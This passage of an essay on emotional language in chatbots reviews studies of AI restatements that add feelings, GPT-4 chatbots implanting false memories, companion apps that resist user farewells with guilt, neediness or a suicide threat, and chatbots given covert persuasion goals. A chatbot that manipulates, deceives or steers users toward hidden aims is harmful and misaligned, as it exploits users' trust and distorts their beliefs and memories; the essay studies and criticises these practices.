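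These models date from 2024, as does the main evidence on what happens when a model is asked to write warmly. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, asked the even older GPT-3.5 to rewrite psychiatrists' notes in "empathetic language" for patients to read. The prompt told it to include only information explicitly stated in the notes. Three psychiatrists checked 20 of the rewritten notes and found 134 errors. Of these notes, 19 contained speculation, 8 attributed a statement or action to the wrong person, and 7 added emotion.

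In one note, "forgot appointment, apologizes" was rewritten to say that the patient "expressed regret". In another, a patient found it hard to set boundaries with her mother, but the rewrite said that her father had this difficulty. The psychiatrists' agreement on what counted as an error was fairly low (0.64, where researchers usually want at least 0.67), so the counts are approximate. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, asking a model for empathy encourages phrases like "expressed regret".

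Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues got much better results with a somewhat newer model. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026), Llama 3.3 summarised sections of interviews about possible early signs of psychosis. Two experts checked a random tenth of the summaries and found that 93.3% fully represented the transcript, but 2.7% contained invented details that affected how the model scored the person's symptoms. In most of these cases, the model wrote that an experience was distressing or interfered with daily life when the person had not said so. The model's instructions mentioned distress and daily functioning as part of the scoring guidance, and the model evidently carried them over into the summaries. An instruction to be comforting could similarly lead a model to add things the user didn't say when restating their message.

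Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what mattered. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026) asked patients what a summary of a medical consultation should contain. Their answers included recent losses, caring responsibilities and the people who support them. The study's five small open models wrote worse summaries of this kind than clinicians did.

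Mistakes can also outlast the conversation if the chatbot has a memory. In an example from *HaluMem* (2025), a user mentions being fascinated by parrots, the chatbot's reply mentions overcoming a dislike of parrots, and the memory system records that the user dislikes them. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a chatbot with a memory answered a question although the past conversations didn't contain the answer. They traced 97.7% of these errors to when the system wrote its memories, often because it had turned a single event into a general fact. If the system stored "user understands that sister's job comes first", that claim might reappear in the graduate's conversations months later, with no sign that the chatbot had made it up.

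### Reflective listening

Therapists also add to what clients say, often on purpose. The psychologist Carl Rogers made reflection central to client-centred therapy in the 1940s and 1950s. It later became a core skill of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that aims to help people find their own reasons to change. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, originally to treat problem drinking.

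Counsellors distinguish simple reflections, which restate or slightly rephrase what the client said, from complex ones, which add depth, insight or new meaning (*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, 2026). *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) gives an example of a complex reflection in which a client says, "I just can't keep using like this," and the clinician answers, "You're certain you don't ever want to use heroin again. Is that right?"

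On the claim-by-claim test, this reply adds certainty and the word "ever", and attributes them to the client. The question at the end makes it acceptable, because the client can say "Well, I don't know about ever", and the clinician learns something from the answer. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to understate a feeling slightly when they aren't sure how strong it is, because people then tend to say more. By that reasoning, "You were disappointed" might have been a good opening, since the graduate might have replied that they were heartbroken.

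Reflections are therefore guesses that the client has a right to correct, and the technique depends on the client doing so. A counsellor can see someone hesitate and ask what was wrong with the guess, but a chatbot working from text can't, and people who feel understood overall may not bother to object to one phrase. *Generative Confidants* (2026) found that chatbots usually began their answers to people's emotional difficulties by reflecting feelings, with openings like "That must've felt..." and "It sounds like you're going through...". This probably helped people feel heard, but it also means that users receive many guesses about their feelings, mostly without being asked whether the guesses are right.

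When a user does object, the chatbot should accept the correction and drop its earlier account of what they said. It could say, "You're right, you never said you understood. I got that wrong."

### Accurate sentences that steer

A counsellor can also steer a client without saying anything inaccurate. In motivational interviewing, a client's statements in favour of changing are called change talk, and statements against it are called sustain talk. Someone who drinks too much might say, "I hate the hangovers, but the pub is where my friends are." A counsellor who reflects only the change talk, the hangovers, reports the client accurately and also encourages them to talk about quitting. If the counsellor keeps doing this, the client spends most of the hour hearing and adding to their own arguments for change.

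Miller and Rollnick openly recommend this sort of selective reflection, and developers have applied the idea to language models. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to write the reply that most improves the chances of success, and adds that affirmations are most useful when the client produces change talk.

Therapists may direct their clients without meaning to. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of Rogers, who believed that a therapist should not direct the client. Truax found that Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others, and that the client came to make more of most of the kinds he favoured. This single case proves little about therapists in general, but one would have expected Rogers to be less likely than most to do this.

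Suppose the graduate writes a longer message, which mentions that the sister forgot two birthdays and once drove four hours to help them move. It ends, "I'm furious with her and I miss her." The chatbot could reply in either of these ways:

> You miss her, and you remember her driving four hours to help you move.

> You're furious with her, and she has forgotten your birthday twice.

Everything in both replies follows from the graduate's message, but the first nudges the graduate towards making up and the second towards a break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about advertising and food labels, where choosing which accurate information to present might itself be manipulative.

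Selective reflection is easier to defend in a drinking clinic, where clients usually come because they want to drink less. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to consider staying neutral on decisions with no obviously right direction, such as whether to have children. The graduate hasn't said whether they want to make up with the sister, so the chatbot has no stated goal to steer them towards. It could use what counsellors call a two-sided reflection, such as "You're furious with her, and you also miss her."

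The claim-by-claim test would show which claims each reply left out, but a single omission could be an accident. To detect a slant, a developer would need to collect many messages that contain both favourable and unfavourable claims about someone, then count how often the model's replies keep each kind.

### Can a chatbot change what someone remembers?

A misstatement does more damage if the user comes to remember it as true. In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that the wording of questions affects what witnesses report. People who had watched a film of a car accident estimated different speeds depending on whether the question said the cars "hit" or "contacted" each other.

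Loftus later worked with researchers at MIT to see whether chatbots have similar effects. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group then took a memory test. The other groups first answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot. One group answered in a survey, another to a scripted chatbot, and a third to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on their answers.

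| Group (50 people each) | False details accepted immediately | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, the GPT-4 group accepted over three times as many false details as the control group. A week later, it accepted less than twice as many, because the control group's memories had got worse. The GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group.

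These results are less surprising because the researchers had told the chatbot to confirm answers that agreed with the false details and to say that other answers didn't fit the evidence. When someone wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match "the records we have" and that the tattoo was easy to miss. No robber had a tattoo, but the person later reported seeing one. Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that giving people feedback on their answers is bound to affect them.

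In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people a news-style article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They split the participants into five groups of 36. After the article, one group did nothing, two read an AI summary of it, and two discussed it with a chatbot. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got a misleading version that mixed false points with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about what the article had said, five of them about the false points.

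People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. The chatbot had a larger effect than the misleading summary. According to the abstract, the summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase could have been due to chance.

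It is unclear how far these findings apply to emotional conversations. The participants were remembering a stranger's robbery or an article they had read once, and the chatbots were set up to mislead them. The graduate lived through the ceremony and has probably thought about it many times since, so a chatbot is unlikely to convince them that the sister was in the third row. Some participants may also have gone along with the "AI police chatbot" without their memories changing.

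Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant memories of invented childhood events. About 30% of participants formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46% when researchers included details from the person's own life and asked them to imagine the event, without showing a photo of it. Supportive conversations are full of personal details, and chatbots sometimes invite people to imagine things. The MIT Media Lab lists therapy among the settings where its findings call for caution.

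Memories of feelings may be the easiest to change, because there is no recording to check them against. In 1992 the psychologist Linda Levine asked supporters of Ross Perot how they felt when he dropped out of the US presidential race, then asked them after the election to recall those feelings. Their memories had shifted towards how they now saw his decision. Similarly, if the graduate comes to accept that the sister had no choice, "you understood she had to work" may start to seem like a memory of the day itself. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users also misremember what they created alone and what they created with AI.

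The experiments show that chatbots can change memories when someone sets them up to do so, but not how often ordinary supportive chatbots do it by accident. To find out, researchers could have people write down an upsetting event, discuss it with an ordinary chatbot and describe it again a month later, then compare the two descriptions claim by claim. A control group would talk about something else instead of the event.

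### Gaslighting and testimonial injustice

The exchange about the tattoo looks a lot like gaslighting. The word comes from *Gaslight*, a play and later a film in which a husband persuades his wife that she is losing her mind. In *On Gaslighting* (2024), the philosopher Kate Abramson treats it as more than lying or disagreeing. A gaslighter tries to make someone feel that their perceptions, memories and reactions are groundless, not just mistaken, so that they stop trusting their own judgement and can no longer disagree. Abramson thinks gaslighters often don't realise they are doing this, but do have a motive, commonly that they can't bear to be challenged.

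On this account, a chatbot with no motives can't gaslight anyone, although a person can use one to do it. Some writers say that gaslighting can be unintentional, and a few apply the term to well-meaning friends who explain away someone's experience of prejudice. This dispute is much like the one over whether manipulation requires intent. The narrower definition is probably more useful, since people who call something gaslighting are usually accusing someone.

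Users can lose confidence in their own judgement even if no one intended it. The worrying pattern is a chatbot that repeatedly contradicts users about their own feelings and then blames the disagreement on them, as in "You're upset, so you may not remember how you really felt." A single "you understood" won't have this effect. Developers can test for the pattern without settling what a model intends by having simulated users correct a misstatement and recording whether the chatbot accepts the correction.

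Testimonial injustice is a different wrong, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Miranda Fricker introduced the term in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In one of her examples, from the film of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

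Fricker's account requires prejudice, so an innocent mistake about someone's credibility isn't enough. It doesn't require a motive to harm, because the listener may not be aware of the prejudice. The restatement "she had to work" gives the sister more credibility than the graduate, but nothing suggests this is because of who the graduate is. It would be different if the chatbot wrote "he hit you" to most users and "you felt that he hit you" to those who mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. Whether a language model can hold a prejudice is debatable, but it can reproduce one from its training data, which is unfair to the user either way.

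Developers can look for this by changing only the user's name, gender or diagnosis and comparing the restatements. Zhu and colleagues provide some related evidence. In just over half of the 15 cases where models' scores differed most from the researchers', the models had treated unusual but normal experiences as symptoms, such as mistrust caused by something bad that had really happened to the person. Llama 3.3 also marked symptoms as present 18 percentage points more often for non-binary participants than for men. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in symptoms, since the difference in false alarms was only 6 points and could have been due to chance.

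### If memory is always reconstructed

Someone might object that there is no original story for a chatbot to misrepresent, so its account is just another version. *Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate the dead, summarises the standard view that people rebuild the past each time they recall it, and reinterpret it to make a more coherent story. The graduate's four sentences are already one version of the day, and the graduate might have written a different one the next morning.

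The objection is correct about memory, but the claim-by-claim test compares the reply with the message, not with what happened at the graduation. The graduate may be wrong about the sister and may even misremember the day, but anyone can check that the message doesn't contain the words "I understood".

It also matters whether the graduate or the chatbot does the reconstructing. If the graduate thinks it over and decides that the sister had no choice, they have changed their mind and can say why. If the chatbot tells them that they understood all along, they may end up with the same belief without a reason for it. They also lose the chance to notice that their view has changed, which might be useful to know the next time they are angry with her.

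Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbots might one day help people, for instance those with post-traumatic stress disorder, by inducing positive false memories or weakening painful ones, though they say this would need extensive ethical consideration. Some people might want that, but a chatbot can make a painful memory easier to live with by offering a new interpretation of it, without requiring the person to forget what they used to think.

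The chatbot need not hold users to their first version. If the graduate comes back in a better mood and says the sister probably did her best, the chatbot can say, "Last week it seemed to you that she had never cared. Has something changed?"

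## When does emotional language serve someone other than the user?

Emotional language serves someone other than the user when a chatbot's words depend more on what a company, researcher or campaign wants from the user than on what the user needs. The user may still benefit, just as a shop assistant on commission can recommend a coat that fits. But the customer has less reason to be reassured when that assistant says "it looks wonderful on you".

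Suppose that the graduate has spent half an hour talking about the sister and types "I'm going to bed now." The chatbot replies:

> Before you go, there's something I noticed about your sister.

This sounds attentive, and perhaps there really is something. But a company that earned money by keeping the graduate awake would also want the chatbot to write this.

### Where the interests of user and company part

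Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases. Someone who opens one after a bad day wants to feel better, and ideally to need it less next week, but the company would rather they came back. Therapists face a similar conflict, since a client who recovers stops paying, but they answer to professional bodies and usually plan for treatment to end.

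How a company charges affects what it gains from a conversation. A company that sells adverts earns more when users spend longer in the app. One that charges a flat subscription doesn't, because each extra message adds to its computing costs, but it does gain from making users reluctant to cancel. A daily limit on free messages can make even a quarrel profitable. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay for more. A moody character and a message limit are enough to produce this without anyone planning it.

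In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) signed up to five of the most popular companion apps, subscribed and then cancelled, recording what they saw. All five contained dark patterns, which are interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer meant them to. One app played a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat. An emotional appeal is harder to recognise as a sales technique than an advert like this, because it sounds like the rest of the conversation.

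### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The conflict is clearest when a user says goodbye, because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of chat logs, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, rising to more than half among some of the longest conversations.

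They then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells real. After it had chatted with an app for four exchanges, the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The apps' replies were real, and the researchers sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish that is run by a public benefit corporation, never used any.

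Advertising alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Chai carried adverts and Replika, at 31%, did not. Several of the apps let users write their own characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random, so some of the clinginess may have come from characters that users wrote to be possessive. The audit can't show whether anyone at the companies asked for these replies or they emerged from training.

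To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments (four, according to the abstract), which they preregistered by publishing their plans in advance. In one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite goodbye or with one of five tactics copied from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it from 0 to 100.

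| Reply to the farewell | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
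| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the polite goodbye did. The paper's headline figure is that people sent up to 14 times more messages, but this is relative to a very low baseline of about one message for every four people who got the polite goodbye. The largest gain in time was about 80 seconds, which is trivial for one person on one evening but less so when an app does this to millions of people every night.

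### Why people stayed, and what it cost the company

The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger played a part with all five tactics, but it increased only the number of messages and words, not the time spent, which suggests that people sent a quick retort and left. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of the extra engagement.

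Others were oddly considerate. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go.

The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about time. People reported their feelings only after the conversation ended, so those who stayed longer might have concluded from the fact that they stayed that they had been curious. In the remaining experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

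Restraint and neediness did the most damage to the company. Participants who read those replies were more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that the company deserved to be sued. The more manipulative a reply seemed to people, the worse its effects on the company tended to be. "One more thing" was an exception. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to quit, complain or blame the company. It was also the tactic that kept people longest, so companies have little selfish reason to drop it. However, participants were reacting to a single exchange with an imaginary app, and people might be less forgiving if they met the tactic repeatedly.

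### When the chatbot seems to need comforting

Fifteen minutes is hardly long enough for anyone to feel that they are abandoning Jessie. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that apps that make money from engagement have an incentive to make a companion seem to need care, because people then want to look after it. The paper predicts that such appeals will work better on users who are already attached.

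This is still only a prediction, but some of Chen and Hiniker's interviews fit it. One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and so ended up giving support when he needed it himself. Another participant had decided to delete her app after an exam, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion when they deleted their account. It suggests that leaving could be easier if users were given a story in which the companion is fine afterwards.

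In the worst case from the interviews, a companion threatened to kill itself when a young woman tried to break up with it. Another user had based the companion on someone from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been in character. It still frightened her, and she is now scared to try such a relationship again.

Chen and Hiniker call these designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They interviewed only 16 people, a few of whom had already posted publicly about their experiences, so the interviews show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

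### Does emotional pressure change minds?

Changing what someone believes is harder than keeping them in a chat for another minute. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro could do it. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition is close to the idea of bypassing reason and is similarly vague, so they measured manipulation with a list of eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, vilifying other groups, and making people doubt their own perceptions or what others tell them.

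The researchers measured propensity, which is how often a model uses such cues, separately from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. A model can have a high propensity and still persuade nobody, but the researchers count the attempt as a harm whatever its outcome.

The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with a chatbot that had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy, but was told not to deceive them. Others talked to a chatbot that also had a covert goal but was told to use manipulative cues. A third group instead read cards that argued mainly for one side. The table shows how many of the people who started out opposed to the goal switched sides. The odds ratios in brackets compare each chatbot with the cards, and a ratio of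 1 means no difference.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

People's behaviour changed less than their opinions. About 40% of those who had discussed a policy with either chatbot agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict the results in another.

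When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. These figures come from the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues. The two chatbots changed about as many minds on policy, so the extra cues achieved very little there. Health was the only topic on which the manipulative version was clearly better at getting people to switch.

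Appeals to guilt and fear, the most obviously emotional cues, predicted less change, while vilifying other groups and casting doubt on people's sources predicted more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting. The AI judge that counted the cues agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult cases.

Emotional appeals may still be harmful in settings that Akbulut and colleagues didn't test. They name companionship and mental health as subjects for further work. Guilt about rail policy from an unfamiliar chatbot may be much easier to ignore than guilt from a companion that someone has confided in for a year.

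### Empathy in a good cause

Gentler techniques can also shift attitudes, and in a direction many people would welcome. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,358 people in total, using a small open model from OpenAI. In the empathy condition, the model validated and paraphrased what people said about refugees, then invited them to imagine a refugee's experiences and feelings. Its instructions ruled out facts, corrections and debate. This resembles reflective listening, except that the intended outcome of the conversation was set in advance.

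Other participants played a refugee in a series of scenes, answered questions about their own views, or had their misconceptions corrected. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. In the first two experiments, with 554 people in the UK and 250 in Kenya, participants gave their views before and after. The table shows how much more each group's views changed than the control group's, in percentage points. "Support" covers concern and a sense of responsibility for refugees, and "policies" covers measures such as housing and job programmes.

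| Conversation | Support, UK | Policies, UK | Support, Kenya | Policies, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +3.6 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Role play | +9.7 | +5.7 | +12.6 | +6.0 |
| Questions about own views | +2.9 | +1.0* | +5.5 | +0.9* |
| Correcting facts | +1.1* | +1.3* | +6.9 | +6.4 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Role play worked best for support, but it lasted twice as many rounds as the empathy conversation. General perceptions, such as whether refugees are a burden or a source of crime, didn't detectably change in any condition. The empathy conversation had modest effects, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from those of a short factual leaflet. In the third experiment, again with 554 people in the UK, only role play had a clear immediate effect, and no effect was statistically reliable after two weeks.

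Participants had agreed to take part, knew that they were talking to an LLM and received a debriefing. The empathy instructions required a neutral introduction, but they didn't require the model to disclose that it was meant to change participants' attitudes. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that governments and charities could use such conversations on a large scale, and they call for transparency when they do. Those conversations wouldn't automatically have the safeguards of an experiment. For example, Akbulut and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz on the debriefing, and few charities would require this of the public.

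### Does a good cause justify hidden steering?

Suppose a charity builds the empathy technique into a free support chatbot without telling users. The graduate mentions that the sister works in a housing office that is "swamped with refugees", and the chatbot gently turns the conversation towards what those families have been through.

Defenders of the charity can point out that refugees' interests count as much as the graduate's. A little more compassion hardly burdens the graduate, and the same change across a whole country could affect policy. Compassion isn't a trick either, since on Noggle's account it fits the situation of someone who has fled a war, and on Klenk's, imagining that person's life may reveal reasons the graduate had overlooked. Charities already put children's faces on posters to move people. If announcing the aim made people defensive, requiring charities to do so would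 leave some refugees without help.

But a poster has the charity's name on it. The graduate confided in the chatbot to talk about a painful day, so using the conversation to change their views on asylum abuses their trust, even if their views improve. The justification is also weaker than in Tonya's case, because Irving was helping her carry out her own decision to leave an abusive partner. The graduate has made no decision about refugees and is only a means of helping someone else.

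A party that wants fewer refugees could use the same technique, asking people just as warmly to imagine a pensioner who has waited nine years for a council flat. Both sides would sincerely call their goal prosocial, so a rule that permits hidden steering for good causes permits it for anyone convinced that their cause is good. Governments have even less excuse for it, because public opinion is supposed to influence them, not the reverse.

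There is also little evidence that secrecy is necessary. Participants in the refugee experiments knew they were talking to an LLM, and many became more supportive anyway. Nobody tested whether stating the aim would have weakened the effect. Unless someone shows that it would weaken it a lot, the charity should state its aim and leave the subject out of conversations about the sister.

### Signs that an appeal serves someone else

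The first question is who gains if the emotional appeal works. A gain for the company proves little by itself, because a company can also profit from a chatbot that helps people. The evidence is stronger when the company gains only if the user does something they had just said they didn't want to do, such as staying online or paying for more messages.

The timing of emotional language is better evidence of whom it serves. A chatbot that is affectionate throughout may just have an affectionate style. If it sounds hurt or needy only when the user says goodbye, turns down an upgrade or disagrees, the emotion is probably there to change the user's mind. Developers can check for this much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending many farewells and reading the replies. But when someone who has been talking about suicide says goodbye, a chatbot should try to keep them talking long enough to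 get help, because resisting that goodbye serves the user.

Another test is to imagine the chatbot explaining why it chose its words. Its question about whether she has missed things before would work just as well if it added, "I asked because I can't judge her from one day." But the appeal to loneliness would stop working if the chatbot admitted, "I said I'd be lonely because people who feel guilty keep typing." The refugee conversation is between these two cases. If the chatbot said, "I'm asking you to imagine this because I hope you'll support refugees more", some people would go along with it and others would decline, as they are entitled to.

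The chatbot could justify to the graduate saying "there's something I noticed about your sister" only if it had noticed something. Even then, it could have included the observation in the same message so that the graduate could go to bed.

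## What should users be told, and what should they be asked?

"Your sister may have wanted to be there" is an honest thing to write to the graduate, but it leaves out a good deal about where the suggestion comes from. The chatbot, or the company behind it, could tell the graduate about four things:

- its identity: "I'm an AI, not a person."
- its abilities: "I've never met your sister, and I know only what you've typed."
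- its technique: "I'm suggesting a kinder interpretation because it might make the day easier to think about."
- its goals: "The company that runs me makes more money if you keep subscribing."

Users can know that they are talking to an AI, that it is taking their side, or how its company earns money without knowing the other two. Most people who open ChatGPT already know that it is an AI, but lay readers often fail to notice when a model takes the user's side. Even users who read a reply carefully can't learn from it how the company earns its money.

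A chatbot's abilities are the most awkward thing to describe, because nobody has settled whether language models feel anything. It can still accurately say that it has no physical heart to ache over a parakeet and that it did not attend the graduate's ceremony. The information it has is simpler to describe, since it comes from the graduate's messages and from whatever the model learned about families in training.

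Disclosure means telling users the facts, and consent means letting them choose. A company can ask for consent at sign-up, for example to a programme of cognitive restructuring or to storing what the user writes. A chatbot can also ask permission during the conversation, just before it does something. A user who accepted the terms months ago hasn't necessarily agreed to have the chatbot question their view of their sister. Permission given during a conversation, however, can't cover a business model that nobody has mentioned to the user. People are also usually calmer at sign-up, which is another reason to ask then.

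### What an AI label does

Researchers have studied identity more than the other three, probably because it is easy to test by showing people the same reply with different labels. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), an early experiment, found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did. But recipients felt less heard when they realised that a message came from an AI.

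Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* that people value a reply less when it is labeled as AI-written. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held for different models, reply lengths and delays. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also rated the reply as less empathic.

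But a label can also help. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 participants on support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. In the first three, people who received support from an AI, or believed they had, were less afraid of being judged than those supported by a human, and this improved their well-being. In the other three, people felt that the AI exceeded their expectations for empathy by more than human helpers did, which made the support seem more effective.

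These results are compatible. The graduate could find a reply less moving because a machine wrote it and still be relieved that the machine won't repeat the story to their cousins. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants were all employed US adults who rated their reactions immediately afterwards, so the relief may not last or extend to more serious trouble. The benefit of low expectations may also disappear as people get used to fluent sympathy from software.

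The relief from judgement can rest on a misunderstanding about privacy. A chatbot won't think less of the graduate, as a relative might, but the company may store the conversation, and its staff may be able to read it. Someone who is told only "I'm an AI" could conclude that the conversation is completely private.

A label also seems to do little to protect people from bad replies. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, labeling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its influence. On this evidence, telling the graduate that they are talking to an AI might make "she has never cared about you" less comforting but no less persuasive.

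### Comfort that depends on a mistake

Rubin and colleagues' findings create a dilemma for anyone who wants chatbots to be both honest and kind. If the graduate feels better believing a person was moved by their story, correcting that belief takes away some of the comfort. A company might say it is kinder to keep quiet.

But the graduate never agreed to be comforted this way. If the comfort works because they think someone on the other end cares, it depends on a belief the company knows is false, and people can't consent to something they don't know is happening. Someone who finds out after six months of confiding in "Emily" could lose the comfort all at once, along with their trust in the next source of help.

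People enjoy some illusions knowingly. Readers cry over Anna Karenina even though they know she never existed. Placebos may also work without deception, although doctors long assumed they could not. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave people with irritable bowel syndrome pills openly described as placebos, and these people reported more relief than others who received no pills. The study did not test chatbots, but it is a reason to doubt that honesty always destroys the benefit.

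Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that telling users a reply came from an AI might weaken some replies more than others. People preferred human-labelled replies mainly when the replies emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. An AI label makes the reader doubt a line like "my heart aches for you". It should do less damage to an accurate restatement, which the graduate can check against what they wrote. A chatbot could therefore keep much of its usefulness by putting more effort into understanding the story and less into claiming to feel something about it.

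When participants in Rubin and colleagues' study wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI. That is a good reason to tell people which one they are getting, since they can't act on that preference otherwise.

### What Koko's users knew

The best-known dispute over this kind of disclosure began in January 2023, when Rob Morris, co-founder of Koko, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people. Koko was a free online service where people, many of them young, gave each other emotional support. Helpers could ask the model to draft a reply, then edit it, send it or reject it. Recipients rated messages written with AI significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times halved. But Morris added that it "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

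Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that the company had done so "without informing recipients". It cited New Scientist, which found no sign of an up-front alert.

Morris disputed this. He told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that Koko had explained the feature when people joined, and that each such message was labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He said the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, who had found the messages sterile after reading a lot of them. He also described the feature as "opt-in".

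These accounts conflict about what recipients knew, and the published reports don't resolve the conflict. Even by Morris's account, recipients were told little more than the sender's identity. A newcomer couldn't tell from the name "Koko Bot" that a language model may have drafted the whole message, or that the company was testing whether this worked. The "opt-in" also doesn't help much if the helper was the one who opted in, because the recipient had more at stake.

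No ethics board reviewed Koko's test, and Koko didn't need a review because it was a private company offering peer support. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, because people who seek this kind of help are vulnerable.

### Showing users the chatbot's thinking

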